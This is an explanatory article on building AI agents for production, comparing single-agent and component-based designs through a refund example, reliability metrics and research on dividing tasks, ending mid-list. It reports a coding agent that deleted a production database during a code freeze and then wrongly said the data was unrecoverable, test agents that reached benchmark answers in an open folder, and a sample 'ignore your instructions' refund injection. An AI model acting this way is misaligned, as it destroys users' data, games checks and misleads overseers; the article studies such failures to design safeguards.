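# Single-agent and component-based AI systems in production: reliability, debugging and accountability

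## The two designs and what production asks of them

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes actions as well as writing text. It can look up a record, edit a file, send a message or move money. Companies run agents in customer service, software development and finance, and build them in two broad ways. In a single-agent design, one agent carries out a task from start to finish. In a component-based design, developers split the system into parts with defined inputs and outputs. A part may be a model, ordinary code, an automatic check or a person who gives or refuses approval.

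Either design can look impressive in a demonstration. An organisation that puts one into production, meaning daily use with real customers, also has to rely on it, find the cause when a run fails, and say who is responsible for the result. Some experienced builders think a single agent with the whole task in view is more coherent and easier to follow. Others think people can hold a system to account only if it has separate parts, with checks and records between them.

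### Inside an agent

A language model on its own reads and produces text. Developers let it act by giving it tools, which are functions in ordinary software, such as a database search or a payment request. The model receives a description of what each tool does and what inputs it needs. When the model's output requests a tool, the surrounding program runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then produces another output, which may contain another request. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, the loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, when it calls a tool that marks the final output, when an error occurs, or when the program reaches a maximum number of turns.

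In an agent, the model chooses the next step, whereas in a workflow, code fixes the sequence in advance and calls a model at set points.

The model acts on the payment system only by writing requests that other software carries out. A developer can add a control point between the request and its execution to check the action, block it or send it to a person. If the developer doesn't add one, the software carries out whatever the model requests.

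When a model produces an output, its only information about the case is its context, which consists of its instructions, the customer's messages and the tool results so far. The context has a maximum size, called the context window, which a long job can exceed. When Anthropic had an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office, the full history of the business would not have fit in the window, so the developers gave the agent tools for keeping notes elsewhere.

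Developers also keep a trace, the step-by-step log of a run, for debugging. Without one, they may see that an agent failed but not why. LangChain (2025), a company that sells software for building and tracing agents, gives an example from Anthropic. Users reported that a team's research agents missed obvious information, and the developers could not tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or broken tools until they added full tracing.

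### One refund, two designs

Suppose an online shop wants software to decide on refunds and pay them. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it involves judgement and exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. A customer bought a coffee machine 34 days ago, using a $40 voucher against the $240 list price. She writes that the water tank arrived cracked and that she was travelling when the parcel came. The shop allows 30 days for returns, and longer for goods that arrive damaged.

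In the single-agent design, the shop gives one agent access to orders, the written policy and payments. The agent reads the complaint, fetches the order, sees that 34 days is over the limit, searches the policy for an exception and finds the rule on damage. It may ask for a photograph. It works out that the customer paid $200 and calls the payment tool. All of this happens in one continuous context, so the agent can still consider her remark about travelling when it makes its decision.

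The component-based design divides the same job:

- **Retrieval:** code takes the order number and returns the order record and the policy clauses for that kind of product.
- **Eligibility:** a model reads the complaint beside those documents and returns "yes", "no" or "unclear", with the clause it relied on.
- **Amount:** code subtracts the voucher and any earlier refund from the price.
- **Approval:** code passes sums up to a limit, say $100, and sends anything larger to an employee, who sees the clause and the sum.
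- **Payment:** code pays only a sum that carries an approval, and refuses to pay the same claim twice.

Only the eligibility step in this version contains a model, and the sequence of steps never varies, so this is a workflow without an agent. The model may misjudge whether the tank arrived cracked, but it cannot pay out $2,000. The drawback is that the remark about travelling reaches the employee only if someone thought to include a field for it. And if the customer would rather keep the machine and receive a new tank plus $30 for her trouble, the system has no place to record that request.

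The vocabulary for this contrast comes mostly from 2024. IBM's *What are compound AI systems?* credits a 2024 post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab with an early vision of "compound AI systems", which combine language models with retrieval systems, agents and external tools. The term was well enough known that year to name a *Compound AI Systems Workshop* (2024), with panellists from universities, Anthropic and LangChain. In December, Schluntz and Zhang distinguished workflows from agents and advised builders to find the simplest solution that works, which might be neither. In a blog note that shares their post's title, *Building effective agents*, Willison complained that most people who say "agents" assume everyone shares their definition, and praised the two for stating theirs. OpenAI uses "workflow" for any sequence of steps towards a user's goal, including one that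 an agent chooses as it goes, so its advice can seem to conflict with Anthropic's when the two are only using the word differently.

By June 2025 the debate had moved to how many agents a system should use. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) set out the objections of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, to multi-agent systems. It appeared within days of Anthropic's post describing a multi-agent research system. LangChain pointed out that the two posts agreed on much, especially on how hard it is to get the right context to each model.

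### The number of agents and the boundaries around them

The choice between one agent and several is about how to divide work among models. Designers must separately decide what checks a model's output must pass before it takes effect, and what record to keep when it does. Much of the debate treats these decisions as one, as if adding agents added checks or using a single agent meant doing without them.

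The refund agent can remain a single agent within a component-based design. It keeps the orders, the policy and its continuous context, but the shop replaces its payment tool with one that files a refund request. Code behind that tool recomputes the refund amount from the order record, applies the $100 limit, calls in an employee where necessary and records the request, the rule and the outcome. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the general mechanism, in which software intercepts each tool call before execution, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer, and records each decision. Not every tool needs this much control, and OpenAI suggests rating each one's risk by whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what account permissions it requires and how much money is at stake. Looking up an order would rate low and paying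 a customer high.

A system can just as easily have several agents and no usable boundary. OpenAI's sample code for a customer-service system contains four agents, which makes it a multi-agent system (one in which two or more parts are agents). A triage agent reads the message and hands the conversation to an agent for technical support, sales or orders, and the orders agent has the tool that starts a refund. The sample shows no check between that agent's decision and the refund. OpenAI adds such protections in a separate chapter on guardrails, which is reasonable in a tutorial, but the four agents don't supply them.

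Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) provides the best evidence that the distinction matters in practice. It covers the second phase of the office-shop experiment, run with the company Andon Labs. In the first phase, a lone agent had lost money, partly by giving discounts to anyone who pressed for them. So the developers added a manager agent, which told the shopkeeper agent that all financial decisions needed the manager's approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic thinks is why they had the same blind spots.

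The shop also had a boundary enforced outside the model. The developers gave the shopkeeper no payment interface, so it had to go to a person before any purchase, whatever the two agents had agreed. Anthropic says one of the changes that helped most was making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before quoting them. But those procedures were only in the prompt, and nothing outside the model enforced them.

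The developers also introduced newer models, better tools and better prompts during the same period, so nobody can say how much of any change the manager caused. Some of the requests for leniency may have deserved approval. Even so, a manager that approves roughly eight requests in nine is a weak check, and Anthropic itself concluded that the manager "wasn't much help" and may have been a hindrance.

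### What a demonstration leaves out

In a demonstration, somebody chooses a task, runs it a few times and watches. If the coffee-machine refund comes out right, the audience learns that the system can handle such a case, but not how often it will. Suppose the system decides 95% of refunds correctly and its mistakes are independent. It will then get all five cases in a five-case demonstration right about 77% of the time. At a thousand requests a day, it will make about fifty mistakes daily, most of them with nobody watching.

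Agents are less reliable than ordinary software over repeated runs because two runs can differ even when the prompts are identical. Errors also compound within a run because a mistake at one step enters the context and later steps build on it. If each of ten steps succeeds 98% of the time and any failure spoils the result, about 82% of runs succeed.

Production systems also receive inputs that no one would have put in a demonstration. An Anthropic employee asked the office shop to contract for a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Some unusual inputs are hostile. OpenAI illustrates its guardrails with a message in which a customer orders the system to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. The Anthropic shop by then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5,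 and Anthropic concluded from it that a wide gap remained between "capable" and "completely robust".

A system can also get worse while its owner changes nothing, because others update the model, tools and outside services it depends on. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported one such case. After weeks of complaints from users of its coding agent, Anthropic attributed the decline to its own engineering. A shop whose refund system had passed every test before such a decline would have had no reason to run the tests again.

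The shop also has to settle disputes. Two months after the $200 goes out, an auditor asks why the shop paid for a return on day 34, or a customer the system turned down asks why she got nothing. The shop then needs post-hoc accountability, which is the ability to establish, after an action, what happened, whether it was permitted and who answers for it. Nian and colleagues distinguish this goal from auditability, the property that makes it possible. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to settle those questions. They claim that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable.

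An audit record is a protected log, complete enough to show what was done, under which rule and by which component. Nian and colleagues name five conditions that the evidence must meet. A trace may fall well short of this standard. Developers design it to help them fix bugs, and it can list every prompt and tool call while leaving out who approved a refund or which version of the policy was in force that day. Without the policy version, nobody can determine whether the refund was allowed. Often, anyone with access to the trace can also alter it.

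### The best case for each design

Builders who favour a single agent start with reliability. Yan argues that every action carries unstated decisions, so parts that cannot see each other's work end up contradicting one another, and the simplest fix is one agent with one continuous context. Debugging then means reading one trace from top to bottom. *Building Effective AI Agents*, Anthropic's guide for business customers, makes the governance case that a single agent approving loans against clear criteria is far easier to audit than three models that collaborated on a recommendation. That seems right as an argument against having several models deliberate, but it is no reason to omit a check on the agent's decision before money moves. For financial transactions and regulated work, Anthropic recommends starting with either a single agent or a fixed sequence of steps.

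The case for components is that each model call becomes an easier task, while code handles exact operations such as subtracting a voucher. When a refund goes wrong, a developer can inspect what each stage received and returned to find where the error came in. In the same guide, Anthropic credits fixed sequences with clear audit trails and predictable behaviour, but concedes that they cope badly with cases their designers did not foresee. For governance, the most important property is that a limit in code holds however capable the model is, so a $100 limit in the payment code applies even if the model has misunderstood the refund policy. Someone still has to choose the limit, and an employee still has to review the cases above it carefully, even when busy.

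## Testing whether a demonstration will hold up in production

An error-free five-claim demonstration rules out very little, since even a refund system that gets 45% of claims wrong would pass it about one time in twenty. More runs narrow down the error rate, but the shop also has to decide what to measure, because two systems with the same average score can behave very differently in daily use.

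### Average success, pass@k and pass^k

Most tests of agents report average success, the share of runs that end correctly. Two other measures need several attempts at each task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k do. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

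pass^k = p^k

and the agent's score is the average over all the tasks in the test.

A steady agent and an erratic agent can both average a 90% success rate. The steady agent always solves the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, while the erratic agent solves each task on nine attempts in ten.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 90% | almost 100% |
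| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

A developer who runs each task eight times and shows the best run will make the erratic agent look almost perfect. This can be fair if the product also selects from several attempts. For example, software can run a coding agent's work against a suite of tests and keep an attempt that passes, so pass@k is roughly what the user gets. Refunds have no such test, and if the first attempt pays out the wrong sum, a correct fourth attempt doesn't help. A component-based design could collect several decisions before paying, but it would still need a way to recognise the right one.

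The steady agent is also easier to deploy. Once the developers learn that it always fails on, say, claims with two vouchers, they can send those claims to an employee. The erratic agent may fail on any claim, so they can't tell in advance which ones to send.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), measures this difference with a single number called outcome consistency. The researchers run each task several times, take the observed success rate p, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. The formula comes from dividing the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), by its maximum of 0.25, which occurs when p is one half, and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five scores only 0.04 on that task.

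An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score of 1, so the score is of little use without the average success rate. Using only a few runs also overstates consistency on average. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 90%, all five runs in a five-run test will succeed more than half the time, making the agent look perfectly consistent on that task. The average score from five runs is 0.71, but the true value is 0.64.

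Older summaries of the study give lower figures because the preprint's formula mistakenly gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. Four readers pointed out the error. The range of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's essay on the preprint, predates the correction.

### What repeated testing found

The Princeton researchers tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The first was a set of 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. The questions require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. The second was τ-bench, from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. In its airline tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers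 used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

They ran each task five times under identical conditions, then varied the conditions. Twelve metrics in four groups summarise the results:

| Dimension | Metrics | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources such as time and money | Five identical runs of each task |
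| Robustness | Share of normal accuracy that survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Tool and login errors at a 20% rate, renamed fields, five paraphrases of each instruction |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines the two | The agent rates its own confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing |
| Safety | How often a run breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | A separate model, GPT-4o, checks the log of each run against a list of rules |

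Calibration is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. Discrimination is whether the agent rates the tasks it got right above those it got wrong. A shop that wants to send doubtful refunds to an employee needs discrimination more, because an agent that answers "80%" every time can be perfectly calibrated without helping the shop choose which refunds to check.

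The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still get a good average.

The group publishes its scores on a dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Three of its pages show the pattern: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers a small model from early 2024; *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*; and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

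| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Runs with no rule broken | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |

The average success rate nearly quadrupled between the oldest and newest of these models, and rule-breaking fell from most runs to about one in sixteen. Calibration also improved greatly. Outcome consistency barely changed, partly because Claude 3 Haiku already failed the same tasks consistently.

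The paper describes five runs per task, but these figures fit three runs better, because 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives it. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven. The whole difference in outcome consistency would then amount to two tasks. GPT-5.5 would have solved 23 or 24 tasks at least once (a pass@3 of about 90%) but only 18 or 19 every time (a pass^3 of about 70%), which is a wide gap for an agent that issues refunds.

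Results on GAIA were worse. Princeton University's *Agent* page lists an average success of 62.8% for GPT-5.5 and a combined consistency score of 0.61, compared with 0.84 on τ-bench. According to Princeton University, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench, with its fixed set of tools, gives an agent fewer ways to go wrong than open-ended work on the web. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task and doesn't always pick the same one.

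Most models handled tool faults well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The most common breaches on τ-bench were incorrect charges or refunds. GPT-5.5 broke few rules, but its breaches had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where a medium breach counts as 0.5 and a serious one as 1.

The two benchmarks cover only a narrow slice of what companies do with agents, and 26 airline tasks are very few. The researchers built only one agent setup for each benchmark. Both were single agents working in a loop, so the results don't show whether a component-based design would be more reliable. A model graded safety, which may have introduced errors. The researchers also set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may make the agents look steadier than they would be at ordinary settings. They did not test deliberate attacks.

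A commercial test partly supports this. Toloka, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, ran 18 models on routine business tasks, five times each. In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, GPT-5.5 did best, succeeding on all five runs for 52% of tasks (its pass^5 score). Toloka has a commercial interest in finding that models need more testing. Still, even its most generous scoring raised GPT-5.5 only to about 60%, which suggests that most of the shortfall came from tasks the model could hardly do at all. On those tasks it behaved more like the steady agent than the erratic one, and the remedy is a better model or a narrower job.

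### Whether enough capability would settle the matter

Two imperfect models with the same average accuracy can fail in quite different ways, and a developer can fix the weak spots, or avoid using the model there, only if the failures are predictable. A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so one could argue that developers should work on capability and let reliability follow. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for a model with perfect accuracy but think it has little practical force for any other.

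They slightly understate the objection, because the room for inconsistency shrinks well before a model becomes perfect. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, which can never be lower than the same formula applied to the average p. The minimum is therefore 0.36 at 80% average success, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

At a thousand refunds a day, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time still makes ten mistakes a day, and if they fall at random, nobody knows which refunds to check. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that unpredictability stops mattering somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised, high-stakes work. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that accuracy.

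They also concede that reliability could be improving quickly even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight-line projection of the trend they measured would bring agents to full reliability in about three years. They don't believe this projection, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That expectation is plausible, but their data can't confirm it.

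How much reliability a shop needs also depends on who acts on the output. An agent that is right nine times in ten can be useful to an employee who reads each refund decision before paying, but it would be a poor choice to pay refunds unattended.

### A stricter bar means shorter tasks

An average also depends on how long the test tasks are, since errors build up over the steps of a run. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, bases its main measure on this dependence. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and runs agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined in the same way.

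In late 2025, METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, one of the 15 models in the Princeton study, could complete tasks of about 4 hours 49 minutes with a 50% success rate and about 27 minutes with an 80% success rate. Requiring the higher success rate cut the task length by a factor of more than ten. The longer figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty, and later models do better. The drop in task length matters to someone planning a deployment because a demonstration of an agent finishing half a day's work is little evidence of which jobs it can do dependably.

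Even an 80% success rate is far too low for an agent that issues refunds unattended. A 99% horizon would be shorter still, and hard to measure, because a few badly written tasks or grading mistakes would outnumber the agent's real failures. Neither horizon shows whether an agent is consistent. An 80% success rate on 27-minute tasks could mean that the agent always solves the same four-fifths of them and always fails the rest, or that it has an 80% chance of solving each one.

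### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the shop will accept at most one wrong refund in a hundred. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs would be 0.99^n, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. So after about 300 runs without a failure, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

If a system completes n test runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Claiming less than one failure in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. A team that wants to allow one failure and still claim a rate below 1% needs 473 runs.

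The calculation assumes that the test claims are a random sample of the claims the system will handle. If the developers chose the test claims by hand, or the set leaves out the Christmas rush, the result applies only to claims like those tested.

It also assumes that the runs are independent, which they aren't if a few cases are repeated. Suppose the shop picks ten claims and runs each thirty times. There is about a one-in-three chance that the steady agent can solve all ten, in which case it will pass all 300 runs and then fail a tenth of real customers. Repeating the same claims is useful for measuring consistency, but running 300 different claims once each gives a much better estimate of the overall failure rate.

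The grading also has to be right. Nearly half the airline tasks in τ-bench had faults such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. Princeton University researchers found that their own test agents could reach the answers to GAIA in a file in an open folder. In many runs, the agent also went straight to a known copy of the answers online. The researchers closed off both routes before producing the final results. A shop that tests on last year's claims could make the same mistake by leaving last year's decisions in the order records.

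Finally, the test result applies only to the version tested. If the developers find a failure, correct the prompt and rerun the same 300 claims, a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they have fitted the system to those claims.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, a company that runs a browser-based programming platform. In little more than a week, the agent had built much of what he asked for. Lemkin then declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no changes without permission. The agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. Its explanation called the deletion a catastrophic error in judgment, and it wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating development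 databases from production ones.

Rabanser and colleagues list the case among failures that their metrics could have revealed beforehand. They argue that grading errors by severity would have shown that the agent could do irreversible damage, and that rewording the instruction not to delete anything would have shown whether the agent still obeyed it. They may be right, but they are judging in hindsight, and tests can easily miss rare failures. If an agent deletes a database in one session out of ten thousand, a test of 300 sessions will miss the problem 97% of the time.

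Testing therefore can't replace enforced limits on what an agent can do where the damage would be severe and hard to undo. Lemkin's prohibition existed only as text in the agent's context, and the agent still had the permissions needed to delete the data.

### A test for either design

The shop can compare a single agent with a component-based system fairly if it tests each as a whole, from the customer's message to the payment. Testing parts separately helps developers find faults, but the whole system can fail even when every part passes its own test, for example because nobody made a field for the customer's remark about travelling.

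1. Define a correct result by what the shop's records should show at the end: the right sum, paid once, to the right customer. List separately the results that the shop will not accept at any rate, such as paying a stranger, and keep them out of the average. Set the pass marks before anyone has seen a score, and set them higher if no employee will check the refunds.

2. Draw at least 300 past claims at random. Two employees should settle the correct answer to each without seeing what either system decides. Store the answers where neither system can reach them. Odd and hostile claims belong in an additional set with its own score, since they aren't a random sample of anything.

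3. Run both designs on a copy of the shop's systems, with no real money, and give them the same model and the same documents. Count a wrong refund as a failure whichever part caused it. When a system passes a claim to an employee, record that as a separate outcome. Otherwise a design could get a perfect score by passing everything to the staff.

4. Run all 300 claims once to estimate the failure rate. Then choose 50 of them at random and run each eight times, to get pass^8 and outcome consistency. Record the cost and duration of every run too, because an agent that takes three tool calls on one attempt and forty on the next is hard to budget for.

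5. Run part of the set again under worse conditions. Reword the customers' messages, change the date format in the order records, and make the payment service time out after it has sent the money. A system that responds to that last fault by paying again has a serious defect, whatever its average.

6. Compare the designs claim by claim. Suppose the single agent gets 20 claims right that the component-based system gets wrong, and the reverse happens on 12. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so the shop should not choose between them on that evidence. The severity of the errors, or the number of claims left for employees, may be a better reason.

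7. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt, a tool or the refund policy changes, with some fresh claims each time. A newer model is not a safe exception. In Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, every version of GPT-5.6 scored below the matching version of GPT-5.5 on 711 private business workflows, although two of the new models beat GPT-5.5 on most public tests. The new models more often found the right information and then went on acting, for instance by creating duplicate records. In a refund system, the duplicate could be a second payment.

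## Working out when to divide a task among agents

A fair test of two designs requires building both, so a developer would like to know beforehand which is likely to work better. The choice matters little for a task as short as a single refund. But suppose the shop also wants software to reconcile its ledger, working through a hundred or more transactions and keeping a running balance. One agent could do the whole ledger in one continuous context, or a chain of agents could each do a few transactions and leave a note for the next. Some researchers have proved that the single agent should do better, and others have proved that several agents should. They disagree mostly because they start from different assumptions about how a long context affects a model and what information the notes leave out.

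### Why a summary can't beat its source

The proof in favour of one agent uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. It means that nobody can add information about a question merely by rewriting the material they already have. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to agents. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context of a single agent, and M the messages that the agents in a team write from C and pass to one another. Then

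I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) is the amount of information C contains about Y. The reason is that anyone who has C could write the same messages and then decide from them exactly as the team would. The lowest error rate achievable from C therefore can't be higher than the lowest achievable from M. The refund form with no field for the customer's remark about travelling is a simple example.

Tran and Kiela state that their result assumes perfect use of the context C, but a real model can fail to use a fact in its context. The result also requires the messages M to come only from C. If a second agent searches a database that the first never opened, M contains something that C doesn't, and the inequality no longer applies.

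Tran and Kiela also insist on comparing a single agent and a team with equal budgets of thinking tokens, because a team that uses five times as many may do better for that reason alone. Tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, and thinking tokens are those it uses to reason before it answers.

Their tests used multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine several facts, from two collections called FRAMES and MuSiQue. They ran four models from three families (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama and Gemini 2.5) with caps of 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens per question, and compared a single agent with five kinds of team. The sequential team is the closest equivalent to a single agent. A planner splits the question into steps, workers take the steps in order, and a last agent writes the answer. In the debate team, two agents answer separately and criticise each other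 before a third settles on an answer. These are the average accuracies over all four models and both collections:

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, no system had room for useful reasoning. From 1,000 tokens up, the single agent beat the sequential team by about four points, but its lead over the debate team shrank to almost nothing. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate scored higher than the plain single agent at every budget from 500 tokens up. Tran and Kiela claim that one agent matches or outperforms a team, but when the team uses debate and has a generous budget, the results support only "matches".

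They also looked at where the sequential team went wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 MuSiQue questions that the team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team's working covered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes turned up an answer the single agent missed but more often led away from the question. In 23 of the questions that only the single agent got right, the team had the right answer in its working but didn't give it as its final answer.

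Tran and Kiela then corrupted the context, using one Qwen3 model. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the sequential team did clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect. Adding irrelevant sentences didn't reverse the order at any level they tried. So a team can outperform a single agent even at equal budgets, but random corruption doesn't closely resemble the clutter an agent accumulates over a long job, and the tests involved no tools.

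### What a second agent can add

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) made a related argument about decisions in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. In the paper's first version, they compared a network of agents with an ideal decision-maker who sees everything the network sees and weighs it by the rules of probability. Unless some agent brings in new information from outside, the network can't do better than the ideal decision-maker, and it does worse to the extent that its messages leave out something relevant. The ideal decision-maker can take in unlimited information, the same generous assumption that Tran and Kiela make.

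A later version divides an agent's failure rate into two parts: failures that would remain even if the agent made the best possible use of its information, and failures that come from using that information badly. Rereading the same material can reduce only the second kind. In the refund case, a reviewing agent with the same file might notice that the first agent misread the damage clause, but it would have to open the customer's emails to find the photograph she sent that nobody attached.

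Ao and colleagues also show that two reports of equal length can leave very different amounts of work. In their example, a service centre can staff eleven of its twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the other. A specialist can report whether a particular provider is free or whether any provider is free. A "yes" to the first question completes the plan, but after a "yes" to the second, the coordinator knows which record to open and still has to read it.

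A handoff note that makes the next step easy can leave the coordinator with far more work later. Suppose most requests concern one of ten ordinary resources, and a few need a backup that may be in any of 1,024 places. If the specialist reports which of the ten are available, the coordinator can answer the usual requests at once, but it may need 1,023 checks to find the backup. If the specialist reports the backup's location instead, the coordinator usually has to look something up, but never more than once.

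### The case for several agents on long tasks

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a task by its depth, the number of steps in the chain of reasoning, and its width, the number of different skills that each step requires. An agent that gets each step right with probability p completes d steps with probability p^d. Now let N agents attempt every step, and let a further agent choose among their answers. If it picks a right answer with probability r whenever one is available, the team succeeds with probability

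[r(1 − (1 − p)^N)]^d

With p = 0.9 and ten steps, a single agent succeeds about 35% of the time. A team of three agents succeeds 99% of the time if the choosing agent never errs, and 59% if it is right in 95% of cases. If it is right in only 90%, the team does slightly worse than the single agent. If the team has any advantage at each step, its relative advantage grows with both depth and width, and without limit as depth increases.

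This proof depends on the agents' answers being independent, which is unlikely when they have just read one another's reasoning. Tang and colleagues also don't account for the team's extra attempts. Their experiments, on 900 maths problems and 2,500 writing tasks, showed larger gains on harder tasks, especially deeper ones. But they used only one model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, and the maths problems were only two to four steps deep. The agents also debated whole problems instead of choosing an answer at each step as they do in the formula.

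*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports an error-free solution to the Towers of Hanoi with twenty discs. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs take 1,048,575 moves. A system that gets 1% of moves wrong would be expected to fail after about a hundred moves, so an accuracy that would look excellent on most tests is too low here.

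One system gave each agent a single move in a longer task. For each move, it collected answers until one led the others by a set number of votes. It discarded answers with warning signs to reduce the errors that several answers share. The system completed more than a million steps without a mistake.

A rough calculation shows how voting can achieve this. Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and all the wrong answers agree. If the system waits until one answer leads by three votes, it picks the wrong move about once in a million, so it has about a one-in-three chance of finishing the puzzle. With a lead of four, the chance is about 99%. But if one move in 100,000 led most answers to be wrong in the same way, the system would meet about ten such moves, and requiring a larger lead wouldn't help.

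The puzzle is also easy to divide because the positions of the discs are all the next agent needs to know. Most business tasks, such as handling a customer's complaint, can't be handed over this completely, though keeping a ledger comes fairly close.

### Context degradation and handoff loss

In the preprint *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) argue that much of the conflict comes from researchers holding different things fixed. Their model includes two effects that reduce reliability. Context degradation is the rise in an AI model's error rate as its context grows. Handoff loss is the reliability lost when one agent passes a task to another with less than the full context. A single agent has more context degradation as the job goes on, while a chain of agents keeps each context short but loses reliability at every handoff.

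If context degradation is zero, dividing the task brings no benefit and every handoff is a pure loss. This is effectively the case that Tran and Kiela, and Ao and colleagues, analysed. Tang and colleagues also assume no context degradation, but they assume no loss at handoffs either. Anchan and Sen conclude that Tang and colleagues' proof is about repeated attempts and has little bearing on dividing a task. They also correct a slip in the printed formula, which applied r once to the whole task; the formula above applies it at every step.

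Good evidence supports the existence of context degradation, although its size varies widely. Anchan and Sen cite a study by Modarressi and colleagues in which eleven of thirteen models fell below half their short-context score once the context reached 32,000 tokens. In their own pilot, they gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, arithmetic problems preceded by irrelevant text. It got 5.5% of answers wrong with almost no extra text and 6% wrong with about 63,000 tokens. But the share of replies missing the requested answer line rose from zero to 25.5%, even though 47 of those 51 replies gave the right number. A program that requires that line would reject about a quarter of the replies, even though a person reading them would see little change.

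A single agent can reduce context degradation by replacing its own history with a summary and continuing. In Anchan and Sen's terms, this divides the task, and the agent incurs the handoff loss even though no second agent is involved.

### Where the two costs balance

Let ε be the probability that a step fails. Anchan and Sen use the loss −ln(1 − ε), because the probability that all the steps succeed is a product, and with logarithms the losses simply add up. For small values, the loss is almost the same as the failure rate. In the simplest version, the loss on a step rises in a straight line with the number of tokens in the context. The calculation needs these quantities:

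- **L** is the number of steps in the task.
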